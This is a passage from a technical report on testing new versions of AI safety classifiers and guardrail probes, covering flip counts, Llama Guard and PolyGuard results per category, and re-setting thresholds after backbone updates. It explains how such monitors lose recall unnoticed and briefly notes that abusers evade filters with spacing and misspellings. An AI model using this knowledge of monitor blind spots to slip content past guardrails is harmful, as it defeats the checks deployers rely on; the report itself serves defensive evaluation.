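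The tester should run the test separately on harmful and harmless items. If the same new version also blocked 120 harmless items that the old one passed, and passed 150 that the old one blocked, a total of 210 items would change from right to wrong and 210 from wrong to right. A test on all the items together would then give a value of zero and hide the fall in recall.

McNemar's test can't detect an update that makes many correct decisions wrong if it corrects an equal number of wrong ones. In the original 10,000-item example, b equals c in both classes, so the statistic is zero. Kübler and colleagues regard this as a strength. They found that two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 changed 8.7% and 9.0% of results, but only the second was significantly less accurate. They conclude that flips alone are not evidence of a worse model. That is true of average quality, but a deployer also depends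 on particular decisions, so it needs both the test result and the flip counts.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

When an item's label is wrong, a flip that looks like a regression is really an improvement, and vice versa. Suppose that 40 of the 120 newly blocked "harmless" items are threats that the annotators missed. Then the new version caught 40 more harmful items and wrongly blocked only 80 more harmless ones. In a set of 10,000 items, 40 wrong labels can change a version's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, but here they account for a third of the new blocks that appear to be mistakes.

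Wrong labels are likely to be more common among flips than elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues found that their retrained classifiers disagreed more often on texts that human annotators had also disagreed on. But the classifiers also disagreed on some texts that the annotators had labeled unanimously, so a provider can't attribute every regression to doubtful labels.

The remedy is to have people relabel the flips without telling them which version gave which verdict. In the example, they would relabel 420 items instead of 10,000. They should check the positive flips as well as the negative ones. Checking only the negative flips would favour the new version, because it could remove mistaken regressions from the count but couldn't add real ones that wrong labels had caused to be counted as positive flips.

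Live traffic usually has no labels at all. A deployer can still run both versions on it and measure how often they disagree. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this rate as a routine check after updates to AI systems:

D = Pr(old verdict ≠ new verdict)

In the 10,000-item example, D is 4.2%, the sum of the negative and positive flip rates. Abbas and colleagues stress that disagreement is not a failure in itself, since the new verdict may be the better one. The items counted in D are the ones for the deployer to inspect. D does not include changes that leave the verdict the same, such as a score that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the threshold is 0.5.

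Even without labels, a deployer can use D, the rate at which the two versions disagree, to check whether a provider's accuracy claim is plausible for its traffic. Bhojanapalli and colleagues show that two models' disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates, because at least one model is wrong wherever they disagree. If a provider reports a 3% error rate for each version but they disagree on 10% of a deployer's traffic, at least one version has an error rate above 3% on that traffic.

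Labelling only the disagreements gives every flip count in the table without anyone reading the other 9,580 items. In the example, reviewers would find that 90 of the 210 items flagged only by the old version were harmful and 120 were harmless, with the same split among the 210 flagged only by the new version. These labels don't give recall, because harmful items that both versions miss go unread. To estimate what share of previously caught harm is lost, the deployer also needs to label a sample of the items that the old version flagged.

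### Toxicity detection across GPT-3.5 versions

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) is an early study of flips in content moderation. Ma and her colleagues asked five models from the GPT-3.5 family, which OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label text as toxic or non-toxic. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update and tested it with four prompts on two datasets. One dataset had 1,000 public comments, 41 of them toxic, and the other had 174 GitHub discussions, 74 of them toxic.

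Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Across all of them, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the combinations where accuracy rose, at least one correct prediction still became wrong. In one such update, accuracy on the public comments rose by 7.7 percentage points, while 1.8% of the previously correct predictions (about 15 comments) became wrong.

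The effect of the update also depended on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on the public comments fell by 9.6 points with a simple instruction but rose by about 4 points when the prompt also included two examples. A deployer therefore can't assume that another company's test of the same update applies to its own prompt.

In the GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions were toxic discussions that the new version missed, although toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the dataset. Accuracy can hide this kind of regression when toxic content is rare. Only 4.1% of the public comments were toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any of the models did with any prompt. A new version could therefore gain accuracy there just by flagging less. That may have happened when text-davinci-003 replaced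 text-davinci-002, since average accuracy rose by 11.8 points on the comments and fell by 16.8 points on the discussions. Ma and colleagues suspect a change in OpenAI's training method, which could have had this effect.

If flips occurred only on borderline items, a tester could skip the easy ones. Kübler and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for checking compressed models. When they ran a model ten times with some randomness, almost half of the questions in a large benchmark never changed result. Testing only the others would still have caught more than 85% of the flips that compression caused.

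Leaving out the easy items is riskier when testing a new version of a safety classifier. Ma and colleagues ran each item 20 times and found that 63.8% of regressions were on items where the model gave the same answer every time. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates to open language models and found none that worked across all tasks. The old model's confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but no better than chance on some programming tasks. A test set should therefore keep the obvious threats and the plainly innocent questions.

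### Alteron and small changes in wording

Alteron, a testing tool released in July 2026, looks for a kind of regression that flip counts on a fixed test set don't show. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) gives the example of a spam filter that still catches "Win a free iPhone now" after an update but no longer catches "Win a free smartphone now". The tool makes small edits to labelled texts, such as adding spaces, changing capital letters or inserting typing errors, and checks whether the classifier's verdict stays the same. Other edits, such as adding "not", should change the verdict. The tool compares the two versions only on texts that both classify correctly before the edit, so the regressions it finds are not already in the negative flip count.

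Hossain and colleagues tried Alteron on four versions of a language classifier from the BERT family, which is much smaller than a chatbot. They retrained a base model, trained a smaller model to imitate it, and then compressed the smaller model's weights. They checked these three updates on nine combinations of dataset and edits, which produced 27 reports containing 81 comparisons. Alteron flagged 16 regressions and rated 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved the simple edits to spacing, capitals and spelling, and most came from the switch to the smaller model.

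In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it also introduced a regression that accuracy didn't show. Among the 7,513 texts that both versions had classified correctly, the share that kept the same classification after a space was added fell from 69% to 45%.

The classifiers in the study judged sentiment, logical relations and news topics, not harm. The number of regressions also depends on how large a drop the tester chooses to flag. Still, the method suits safety classifiers well, because people trying to get abuse past a filter already misspell words and add spaces.

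### People who have learned the old errors

Negative flips can do extra damage when people work alongside a classifier. A moderator who has used one for a year may know that it is reliable on threats and poor on sarcasm, and will check its sarcasm verdicts more closely. If an update shifts errors to threats, the moderator will keep trusting verdicts that are now less reliable.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in medicine. A doctor learns that a system with 95% accuracy reliably predicts which elderly patients will return to hospital. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors and may act on them.

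Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with paid online workers, who played a game in which an AI assistant judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its advice, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no gain. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

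Halfway through the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it did, they earned less than players whose assistant had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The objects were imaginary and the players had no expertise, so the size of the effect may differ for moderators. Moderators may also take longer to notice the change, because they rarely see the results of their decisions, while the players saw the result every time.

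Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of items the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It equals one minus Sheng and Lu's negative flip rate. Bansal's team trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data ranked cases better in every test, but their compatibility scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76. Most updates to a safety classifier involve a smaller change than a 25-fold increase in data, so their compatibility scores should be higher.

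Like the NFR, the compatibility score needs separate figures for harmful and harmless items. In the 10,000-item example, the score is 97.8% overall but 88.8% for harmful items. The lower figure is the relevant one for a moderator who no longer double-checks the threats that the classifier used to catch.

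## Breaking the results down by category, language and policy

Flip counts for a whole test set can still hide a loss in one category of harm or one language. Outsiders can check for such losses in Meta's Llama Guard series, because Meta publishes the models and several versions can be run on the same items. Llama Guard gives a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the codes of any harm categories it finds. Version 4 came out on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it a "drop-in replacement" for the two larger models of version 3. But *Llama Guard*, a page in the documentation of mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, lists version 4 as deliberately unsupported because of its image-processing software.

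### What the averages in Meta's card can hide

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, a document describing the model and its test results, compares it with version 3 on Meta's own test set. The results below are from the Hugging Face copy, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, with percentage-point changes from version 3 in brackets.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% (+4) | 11% (−3) | 61% (+8) |
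| Other languages | 43% (−2) | 3% (−1) | 51% (0) |
| One image | 41% (+10) | 9% (0) | 38% (+8) |
| Several images | 61% (+20) | 9% (−1) | 52% (+17) |

Each English figure is an equally weighted average over 13 categories of harm, so gains in some categories can offset a fall in recall in another. For example, the reported gain of 4 points could include a 20-point fall in one category if the other 12 gained 6 points each. The card has no figures for individual categories, so a deployer can't rule this out.

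Equal weights also rarely match a deployer's traffic. Suppose hate speech makes up 70% of the harmful posts on a forum, and the other 12 categories share the rest. If recall falls by 12 points on hate speech and rises by 1 point on each of the others, the forum's overall recall falls by about 8 points, although Meta's average would not change.

The figures for other languages are averages over French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A 2-point fall in average recall could mean a fall of 2 points in every language or of about 14 points in only one. F1 stayed flat because version 4 also flagged fewer harmless items.

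Meta's previous model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, lists results for each language separately. Between versions 2 and 3, the false-positive rate averaged over the seven languages fell slightly, from 4.1% to 3.8%, but it tripled in French (from 1.2% to 3.6%), almost doubled in Portuguese (from 3.2% to 6.0%) and rose from 0.1% to 2.3% in Spanish. F1 in French also rose, from 0.911 to 0.943, so someone deploying the classifier in French who checked only F1 would have missed the extra wrongful blocks.

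Compressing a model can also affect languages unevenly. When Meta stored version 3's weights at lower precision, recall on AI responses fell 0.6 points in English and 2.0 points in the other languages.

A deployer moving from version 2 to version 4 can't add up the changes in the two cards, because Meta evidently used a much harder test the second time. The older card gives version 3 an English F1 of 94%, but its score works out to 53% in the newer card, where version 4 scored 61% after a gain of 8 points.

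### Llama Guard on Instagram's rules

The independent benchmark *POLY-GUARD* reports results for individual categories. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to test 19 guard models, including all four generations of Llama Guard, on rules from more than 150 published policies. They collected the policies with a software agent and used GPT-4o to turn them into over 1,000 specific rules. For social media, they had language models with weak safety training write posts that broke each rule, then used a second prompt to turn each post into a harmless one on the same subject with as few edits as possible. Each item's label therefore comes from the instruction that produced it, and some labels will be wrong.

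The Instagram part has 17,064 items in 23 categories, and about half of the items are violations. Average F1 rose with every version, from 0.294 to 0.485, 0.575 and 0.605. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4, below version 1's 0.769.

Version 4 caught the same share of hate speech as version 3 (67%), but it wrongly flagged 15.9% of the harmless posts in that category, up from 5.0%. On violent threats, recall fell from 55% to 45% and the false-positive rate rose from 7.7% to 16.5%.

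Between versions 3 and 4, F1 fell in 10 of the 23 categories and the false-positive rate rose in all 23. Recall also fell in five categories: violent threats, child sexual exploitation, sexual solicitation, human trafficking and personal data. Changing a threshold moves recall and the false-positive rate in the same direction, so a threshold change alone can't explain the results in these five categories, where version 4 was worse at telling violations from harmless posts.

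These results and Meta's card, which reports a 3-point fall in the English false-positive rate, can both be right because the tests used different material. Meta tested AI responses against its own categories, while Kang and colleagues tested social media posts whose harmless versions closely resemble the harmful ones. Kang and colleagues' test is more relevant to a deployer that moderates a forum, and Meta's is more relevant to one that screens a chatbot's answers.

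### Are the GDPR rules a fair test?

The steepest decline in PolyGuard is on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, where F1 fell from 0.644 for Llama Guard 2 to 0.327 for version 3 and 0.060 for version 4. For some of these items, Kang and colleagues used a language model to turn real court cases into requests for help breaking the same rules. They tested the requests both alone and in conversations that included an AI's reply.

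F1 is a poor measure here because, when half the items are violations, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than any of the three versions scored. The smallest version 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.509 but did no better than chance, flagging 44% of the violating requests and 48% of the compliant ones.

Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall gives a better measure of how well a classifier separates violating from non-violating content. For the requests, the difference was 43 points in version 2, 11 in version 3 and 6 in version 4, so the decline also appears on this measure. For the conversations, it was 42, 33 and 0. Version 4 flagged only 0.3% of the violating conversations, which is so low that a fault in the test set-up could be the cause, so the results for the requests are more reliable.

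One can object that Meta never trained Llama Guard to enforce the GDPR. Llama Guard's privacy category covers sensitive, non-public information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security. The GDPR also regulates consent, storage periods and automated decisions, so a company that asks for help keeping customer records too long may break the law without exposing anyone. Kang and colleagues also ran the models with their default settings, so the prompts did not contain the GDPR rules. If this objection is right, version 2 was flagging content outside its policy, and later versions corrected that.

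The objection is right about what Meta intended, and the GDPR scores don't show that version 4 is worse at its own task. But the cards for versions 3 and 4 define privacy in the same words, so no published policy change explains the drop from version 3 to version 4. Version 2 caught 48% of the violating requests and flagged only 6% of the compliant ones, so it wasn't flagging at random, and a deployer that relied on this detection would have lost it. The objection also doesn't apply to the five Instagram categories that got worse on both measures, because Meta's own definitions include threats, trafficking, prostitution, child sexual exploitation and sensitive personal information.

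A fairer test would be to put the GDPR rules into the prompt and rerun each version. Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions in this way.

PolyGuard's results for the EU AI Act are weaker evidence. On single requests, all 19 models flagged compliant requests at least as often as violating ones. Llama Guard 2, for example, flagged 91% of the compliant requests and 50% of the violating ones. This may be because the data was generated with instructions to make violations subtle and to include words such as "fraud" and "suicide" in compliant requests. Llama Guard 4 had a much lower F1 on these rules than Llama Guard 2 (0.053 against 0.478), but it improved on compliant requests, flagging only 28% of them.

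### Separating errors from policy changes

When a provider changes its policy along with its model, the new model stops flagging some content by mistake and some because the new policy allows it. To tell these apart, the provider needs to compare the old and new models under both policies.

The provider should start by matching each old category to the new ones that cover the same content. If one category has split in two, as Mistral's category for dangerous and criminal content did, the provider should compare the old flags with flags in either new category. If a category is entirely new, the provider should calculate the overall results with and without it. Otherwise, everything the new category correctly catches will look like a wrongful block.

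Matching categories by name isn't enough, because the same name can have different definitions. In Llama Guard 4's model card, Meta limits the privacy category to information that could harm someone's security, but in the prompt guide it defines the category as any sensitive personal information about private individuals. A private person's harmless but embarrassing medical history might fall under the guide's definition but not the card's. A deployer that copies the guide's text into its prompt may therefore be enforcing a broader policy than the card's.

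Next, annotators label a shared sample under each policy without seeing either version's verdicts. Suppose the old version caught 800 items that were harmful under the old policy, and the new version misses 120 of them, or 15%. The new labels might divide them like this:

| Label under the new policy | Caught by the old version | Missed by the new version | Reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
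| Harmful | 700 | 70 | Error |
| Allowed | 60 | 35 | Policy change |
| Annotators disagree | 40 | 15 | Disputed label |
| Total | 800 | 120 | |

The new version made clear errors on 70 of 700 items, or 10%. If all 40 disputed items count as harmful, the figure is 85 of 740, or 11.5%. The new version also still flags 25 of the 60 items that the policy now allows, and these errors would count as correct under the old labels.

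A deployer's rules may differ from the provider's new policy. If they still ban the 60 items, the 35 that now get through are regressions for the deployer, even if the provider meant to allow them. The deployer should therefore also label the sample under its own rules.

If a classifier reads its policy from the prompt, the tester can also run the old and new models under both the old and new policies. If the new model misses an item under both policies, the new wording isn't the cause. If it catches the item under the old wording but misses it under the new, the wording is the cause, and the provider can decide whether it meant to allow the item. The provider should write down the intended changes before looking at any flips, because an awkward regression is easy to explain away as a policy change.

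### Chance results among a hundred cells

Results for small groups vary even when little has changed. Red Hat compared a compressed copy of Llama Guard 4 with the original on several public datasets. Recall fell from 77.6% to 76.1% on AART and rose from 93.1% to 93.8% on AdvBench Behaviors. Differences this small may not reflect a real change, and a tester who examines more groups will find more of them.

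Llama Guard's 13 categories and eight languages make 104 combinations. If two versions were equally good and a tester checked each combination for a fall in recall at the usual 5% significance level, about five would show a "significant" fall by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm would be over 99%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A fall in any one cell is then significant only if its p-value (the probability of a fall at least this large if the versions are equally good) is below 0.05/104, or about 0.0005. In the exact version of McNemar's test, a cell with no positive flips would need at least 12 negative flips to reach that level.

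This strictness can let real regressions go unnoticed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the cells it flags, for example to 10%. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit equal to its rank times 0.10/104. The tester then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit and flags every cell up to that point. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.0024 and 0.0090, and all the others are above their limits. The limits for these four are about 0.0010, 0.0019, 0.0029 and 0.0038, so the procedure flags the first three cells. Bonferroni would flag only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for a release check, where missing a regression can be worse than taking a second look.

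Neither method helps if the cells are too small. The next table shows roughly how many harmful items a cell needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall, assuming that the new version also catches some items that the old one missed, and that these make up 5% of all harmful items in the cell.

| Fall in recall | One cell tested alone | 104 cells with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 45 | 125 |
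| 10 points | 120 | 340 |
| 5 points | 370 | 1,030 |

A reasonable minimum is therefore 125 harmful items per cell, or 13,000 in all, and even that many would reliably detect only very large losses. Checking the false-positive rate takes a similar number of harmless items.

Few deployers have that many labelled items. They can test each category across all languages and each language across all categories, which takes 21 tests instead of 104, but averaging may hide a loss confined to one cell. They can also choose a few critical cells in advance, such as child sexual exploitation in their main language. With five such cells, each tested at the 1% level, about 200 harmful items per cell would be enough to detect a 10-point fall. In cells with fewer items than the minimum, someone should read the individual flips, since a single missed threat can matter without being statistically significant.

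Flagged cells should then be retested on new items. A false alarm has only a 5% probability of recurring at the 5% level, so retesting would reduce the expected number among 104 cells from five to about 0.3.

By these standards, Llama Guard 4's loss on violent threats is unlikely to be due to chance. The published rates imply that the category has at least 400 violating posts. Even a test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.001, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 23 categories. False-positive rates also rose in all 23 categories. If the versions were equally good, the probability of this would be less than one in 8 million.

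PolyGuard's results for OpenAI's moderation models are harder to interpret. On Discord's rules, average recall rose from 6.9% with the older model to 15.5% with the newer one, but recall on child safety and exploitation fell from 27.6% to 24.9%. That fall amounts to about 14 of the category's roughly 500 violating items. If the two models had been tested on separate samples, a fall this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The newer model also caught less in Spotify's child safety category (18.6%, down from 21.0%), but about twice as much in YouTube's. A deployer that runs a service for children should retest this category with its own items before switching.

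## Checking and re-setting the threshold

An item-by-item comparison is useful only if each version runs at a suitable threshold. An update that changes the score scale can make the old threshold too strict or too lenient. Researchers often check updates with AUROC, which can't detect this problem.

### Why AUROC misses a moved threshold

AUROC depends only on which item scores higher in each pair of a harmful and a harmless item. If an update replaces every score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function, the order within each pair stays the same, and so does AUROC. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this and notes that a function with flat stretches creates ties, which can change AUROC. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, doesn't change under a strictly increasing function either,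 according to *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019). The deployer could still reach the old operating point after such an update, but would need a new threshold.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless items are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful items have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of harmless items. The table shows what happens at that threshold if an update changes every score in the same way.

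| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Spread 20% wider, then up by 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |

In the third row, the classifier flags a harmless item if 1.2s + 0.5 is at least 2.326, where s is the item's old score. That requires s to be at least 1.52, and about 6.4% of harmless items score that high. A service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would wrongly block 6,400 of them instead of 1,000. After the change in the last row, the classifier would miss 43% of harmful items instead of 25%.

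Strict thresholds are more sensitive to such changes. Raising every score by 0.5 multiplies a 1% false-positive rate by 3.4, but a 5% rate by only 2.5.

### Frozen probes on 16 model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured how far real updates move the operating point. They trained each linear probe on 4,000 labelled prompts to detect harmful ones, and set its threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the backbone with its successor, left the probe and threshold unchanged, and scored the same test prompts again.

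Shire and Kim did this for 16 updates to open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for 18 tests in total. Because a 1% threshold depends on a few high-scoring prompts, they repeated each test with 1,000 different splits of the harmless prompts and averaged the results. The table shows five of the tests. A "base" model has learned only to continue text, while an "instruct" model has had further training to follow instructions.

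| Backbone update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 to 0.791 | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 to 0.681 | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 to 0.570 | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, between two stages of instruct training | 1.05 | 0.829 to 0.837 | 0.986 to 0.986 |
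| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 to 0.365 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, in the first row, was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in that row is an average over the splits, so it differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any test.

Recall rose in all 10 tests where false positives at least doubled, so the harm in those cases was that more safe prompts were wrongly blocked. For example, at one layer of the Mistral base model, the probe flagged 5% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts before the update to the instruct model and 48% after it. These prompts are harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

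The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect, making the probe much too lenient. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous level and recall halved, but AUROC fell by only 0.004. A deployer that checked only AUROC could miss such a loss of recall. This was the only one of the 18 tests with this result, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

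Comparing embeddings directly was no more reliable. On a common similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves, once on general instructions and once on a safety dataset. Measured on a log scale, the safety training moved the false-positive rate about five and a half times as far from its target as the general training did, and 25 training steps were enough. They suggest that safety training moves the embeddings of harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They did only one training run per dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a team that fine-tunes its chatbot to be safer should not assume that its probes will be unaffected.

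### Why the two groups of updates are not comparable

The 18 tests fall into two groups. In the first, which mostly covers updates from a base model to an instruct model, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 tests. In the second, which mostly covers updates from one instruct model to another, it doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by more than half in 1. This might suggest a deployer is fairly safe once its backbone is an instruct model.

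The study can't support that conclusion, because the groups differ in other ways too. In the first group, Shire and Kim fed every model plain text. In the second, they put each prompt into the instruct model's chat template, and in three cases the update also changed that template. They chose the first group of updates without a fixed rule and the second with a rule written down in advance. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

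Another result suggests that how the probe reads the backbone matters a great deal. The probes in the second group averaged the embeddings over the user's message. When Shire and Kim used only the embedding at the last position of the prompt, no false-positive rate doubled and three fell by more than half. They also chose the layer again for this variant, so the cause isn't certain, but the same update can evidently make one probe too strict and another too lenient.

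The target also matters, because a looser one reduces the relative change in the false-positive rate without removing it. Of the 11 tests in which the rate at least doubled or halved at the 1% target, five did not reach either mark at 5%. In these five, the rate rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 at 1% and by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 at 5%.

### Checking for a shift without new labels

The example with normal distributions used two kinds of change, a shift and a wider spread. Shire and Kim found that these two account for most of what happened in the real updates. Their "two-moment model" takes the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the harmless scores before the update, and the corresponding μ₁ and σ₁ after it. It then converts each old score:

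new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The share of converted scores at or above the old threshold is the model's estimate of the new false-positive rate.

For the second group of updates, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions about the model's accuracy before they had any test scores. They checked seven layers of each of the nine backbones. In 90.5% of these 63 cases, the model matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Many of the cases were easy because the rate had barely changed. In the 22 where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was that accurate in 17, while a version that left out the change in spread was that accurate in only 9. The model requires scores from after the update, so it can be used to explain a change but not to forecast one.

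A deployer can use the same idea as a check. It runs its stored harmless prompts through the new backbone and calculates

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the threshold and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. G estimates how many times higher the false-positive rate has become. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the third row of the earlier example, G is 6.4.

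Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. On average, the false-positive rate had doubled or halved in about 103 of them. The check flagged 91.8% of these and passed 89.8% of the others. A rule that raised an alarm if AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 flagged 1.9%.

Counting the stored prompts at or above the old threshold worked about as well as the formula. It flagged 93.6% of the damaged combinations and passed 88.6% of the others, so most deployers can just count. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a general test for any change in the scores, flagged 96.6% of the damaged combinations, but it also flagged almost half of those where the threshold still worked.

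### Simulated drift and real updates

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained toxicity classifiers on the embeddings of 10,000 news-site comments, then simulated a backbone update by adding random noise to the embeddings. A small amount of noise cut AUROC from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a deployer monitoring it would have had little warning. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

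Sahoo and colleagues' formula for the noise implies a much larger drift than the roughly 1° they describe. They scaled each embedding to a length of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 dimensions. The noise therefore has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31°.

Real updates can move embeddings just as far without this effect. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors, including versions that learned to reason from a stronger model's answers. In those reasoning models, individual prompt embeddings rotated by roughly 16° to 38°. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011.

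An update applies the same new weights to every item, so similar items tend to move together and much of their order survives, whereas random noise moves each item in its own direction and scrambles the order. A linear probe's score also doesn't change when an item moves at right angles to the probe's weights. Tsatsos found that the unchanged probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts available in the reasoning models' embeddings.

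Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update. They also report a collapse after adding the same small vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain because the change should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and keep them in almost the same order. Their experiment shows that confidence can stay high after a complete loss of accuracy, but it is weak evidence about how often updates cause such a loss.

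Real updates can still damage the ranking. Duan's probes often lost AUROC after fine-tuning, and results varied widely between tasks. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, 36% for those that detect harmful prompts and 8% for those that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones. After fine-tuning, AUROC ended below 0.70 in about one in seven tests. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, report a similar loss of 8 to 10 points on a small Qwen model after training it to refuse harmful requests.

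A modest fall in AUROC can also hide a larger loss of recall at a strict threshold. For Duan's harmfulness probes, the median fall was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Duan didn't report how the false-positive rate changed at the old threshold, so these results don't show whether a deployer would also have had more wrongful blocks.

The median fall in AUROC was 0.037 after Duan's fine-tuning and about 0.009 after Shire and Kim's. Part of the reason may be that Shire and Kim read each backbone at the layer where the probe worked best, while Duan combined results from six layers. The two studies also used different models, data and tasks. A deployer can't know in advance which result its update will resemble, so it should check the ranking and the threshold separately.

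### How to re-set the threshold

If only the threshold is wrong, a deployer can correct it with harmless items alone.

1. Keep a set of harmless items from normal traffic that nobody used to train the classifier. Store the items themselves as well as their scores, because the new version has to score them again.
2. Score them with the new version, using the same prompt template and software as in production.
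3. Count how many reach the old threshold. If the share is close to the target, the old threshold can stay.
4. If not, sort the new scores and take the quantile that matches the target. With 1,000 items and a target of 1%, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score.
5. Run the new version at this threshold on labelled harmful items, and compare its recall with the old version's.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives the general rule for step 4. With n items ranked from lowest to highest score and a target rate α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 1,000 items and a 1% target, this is rank 991, the tenth-highest score. If future harmless items come from the same population, the expected false-positive rate is at most 1%.

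In the example with the wider spread, the new threshold would be about 3.29. It would restore the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 75%, because the update had not changed the order of the items. Shire and Kim tried the method in the nine tests in their first group, with 1,000 stored prompts each. In every test, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. They tried the method only on probes, but it needs only scores, so it should work for any classifier that returns them.

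### How many harmless items to keep

Even when the average false-positive rate is close to the target, a single new threshold can miss it. With 1,000 reference items and a target of 1%, the true false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points and will fall between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. It varies because the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, which would be different in another sample of 1,000.

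Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for choosing the sample size. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r in 95% of cases, a tester needs about

n = 4 / (r²p)

harmless items. A target of 1% with an error of 25% either way (0.75% to 1.25%) needs 6,400 items. A target of 0.1% with the same relative error needs 64,000. These numbers are large, but harmless items are much easier to collect than harmful ones.

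Some deployers need more than a correct average, for example because they have promised customers a maximum rate of wrongful blocks. The Neyman–Pearson rule, which *VoteAlign* (2026) uses to set the threshold of an attack detector, limits the probability δ of exceeding the target. It chooses the lowest rank k for which

Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) (1 − α)^i α^(n−i) ≤ δ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With 1,000 items, a 1% target and a 5% risk of exceeding it, k is 996, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The rule needs at least 299 items to give any threshold at all for these values.

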